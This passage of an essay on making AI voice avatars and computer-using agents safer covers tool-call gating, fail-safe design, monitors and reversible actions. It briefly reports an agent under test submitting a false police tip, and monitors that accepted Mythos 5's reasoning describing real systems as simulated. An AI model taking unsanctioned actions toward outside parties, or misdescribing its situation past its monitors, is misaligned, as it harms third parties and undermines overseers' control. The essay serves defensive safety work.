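Testing the voice and the computer control separately would miss most of these failures. Emma's breakdown was only unpleasant to watch, but the same breakdown could do real damage if the avatar were moving files at the time.

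The company should prioritize the meeting and the payment, because other people can't forget what they have heard and a payment may be hard to recover. For "stop", 3,000 trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of one in 1,000. It would be easier to give the user a key that cuts off the mouse and keyboard without involving either model.

Doshi and colleagues propose a general form of this idea, in which software outside the agent checks each tool call and blocks it, allows it, asks the user or requires a certain next step. For the avatar, it could allow reading files, require a click from the user before any payment, and block messages that contain private information. They analyzed a formal model of their calendar agent and found that with such rules, no sequence of steps up to a fixed length leaked private data. They had not yet built the system. The guarantee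 depends on correct labels, because the software can't protect a medical message that nobody has marked as private.

### Failures that nobody can name

Probably no one at Nuance Labs had listed "screams when asked to say the letter A a hundred times" as a possible failure. Some behaviors will surprise even a careful developer, and a critic of listing and testing could reasonably argue that the worst failures will be among them.

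A developer can prepare for such failures without identifying each one in advance, because outputs can cause harm through far fewer channels than there are possible behaviors. A voice reaches people through a loudspeaker, and an agent changes the world through files, accounts and network connections. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies from other fields that apply to these channels, including designs that fail safely, compartments that keep damage from spreading, and systems built stronger than necessary. A limit on sudden changes in loudness and pitch might have cut Emma off within a second. If Anthropic's test software had blocked every form submission except those on an approved list, it would have stopped the false police tip even if no one had anticipated that the model might contact the police.

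These measures have gaps too. A list of approved websites might well have included the Medicare portal, because OpenAI's agent had a legitimate reason to visit it. Monitors can miss a problem, as when those that Anthropic tested on Mythos 5's reasoning accepted its description of real systems as simulated. Kyutai's measure of unusual token patterns is more promising for faults that no one has named in advance, because it responded to gibberish, noise and repetition, but it would probably not detect a fluent reply in the wrong voice.

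Developers can rely on undoing the damage from some outputs more than others. They can back up a folder before an agent changes it and hold an email for a minute before sending it. They can also hold a picture before showing it, though the user has to wait briefly. Live speech allows almost no delay, since a pause of even a second or two makes conversation awkward, and nobody can take back a sentence that a user has heard. Anticipating failures therefore matters more for speech than for actions.
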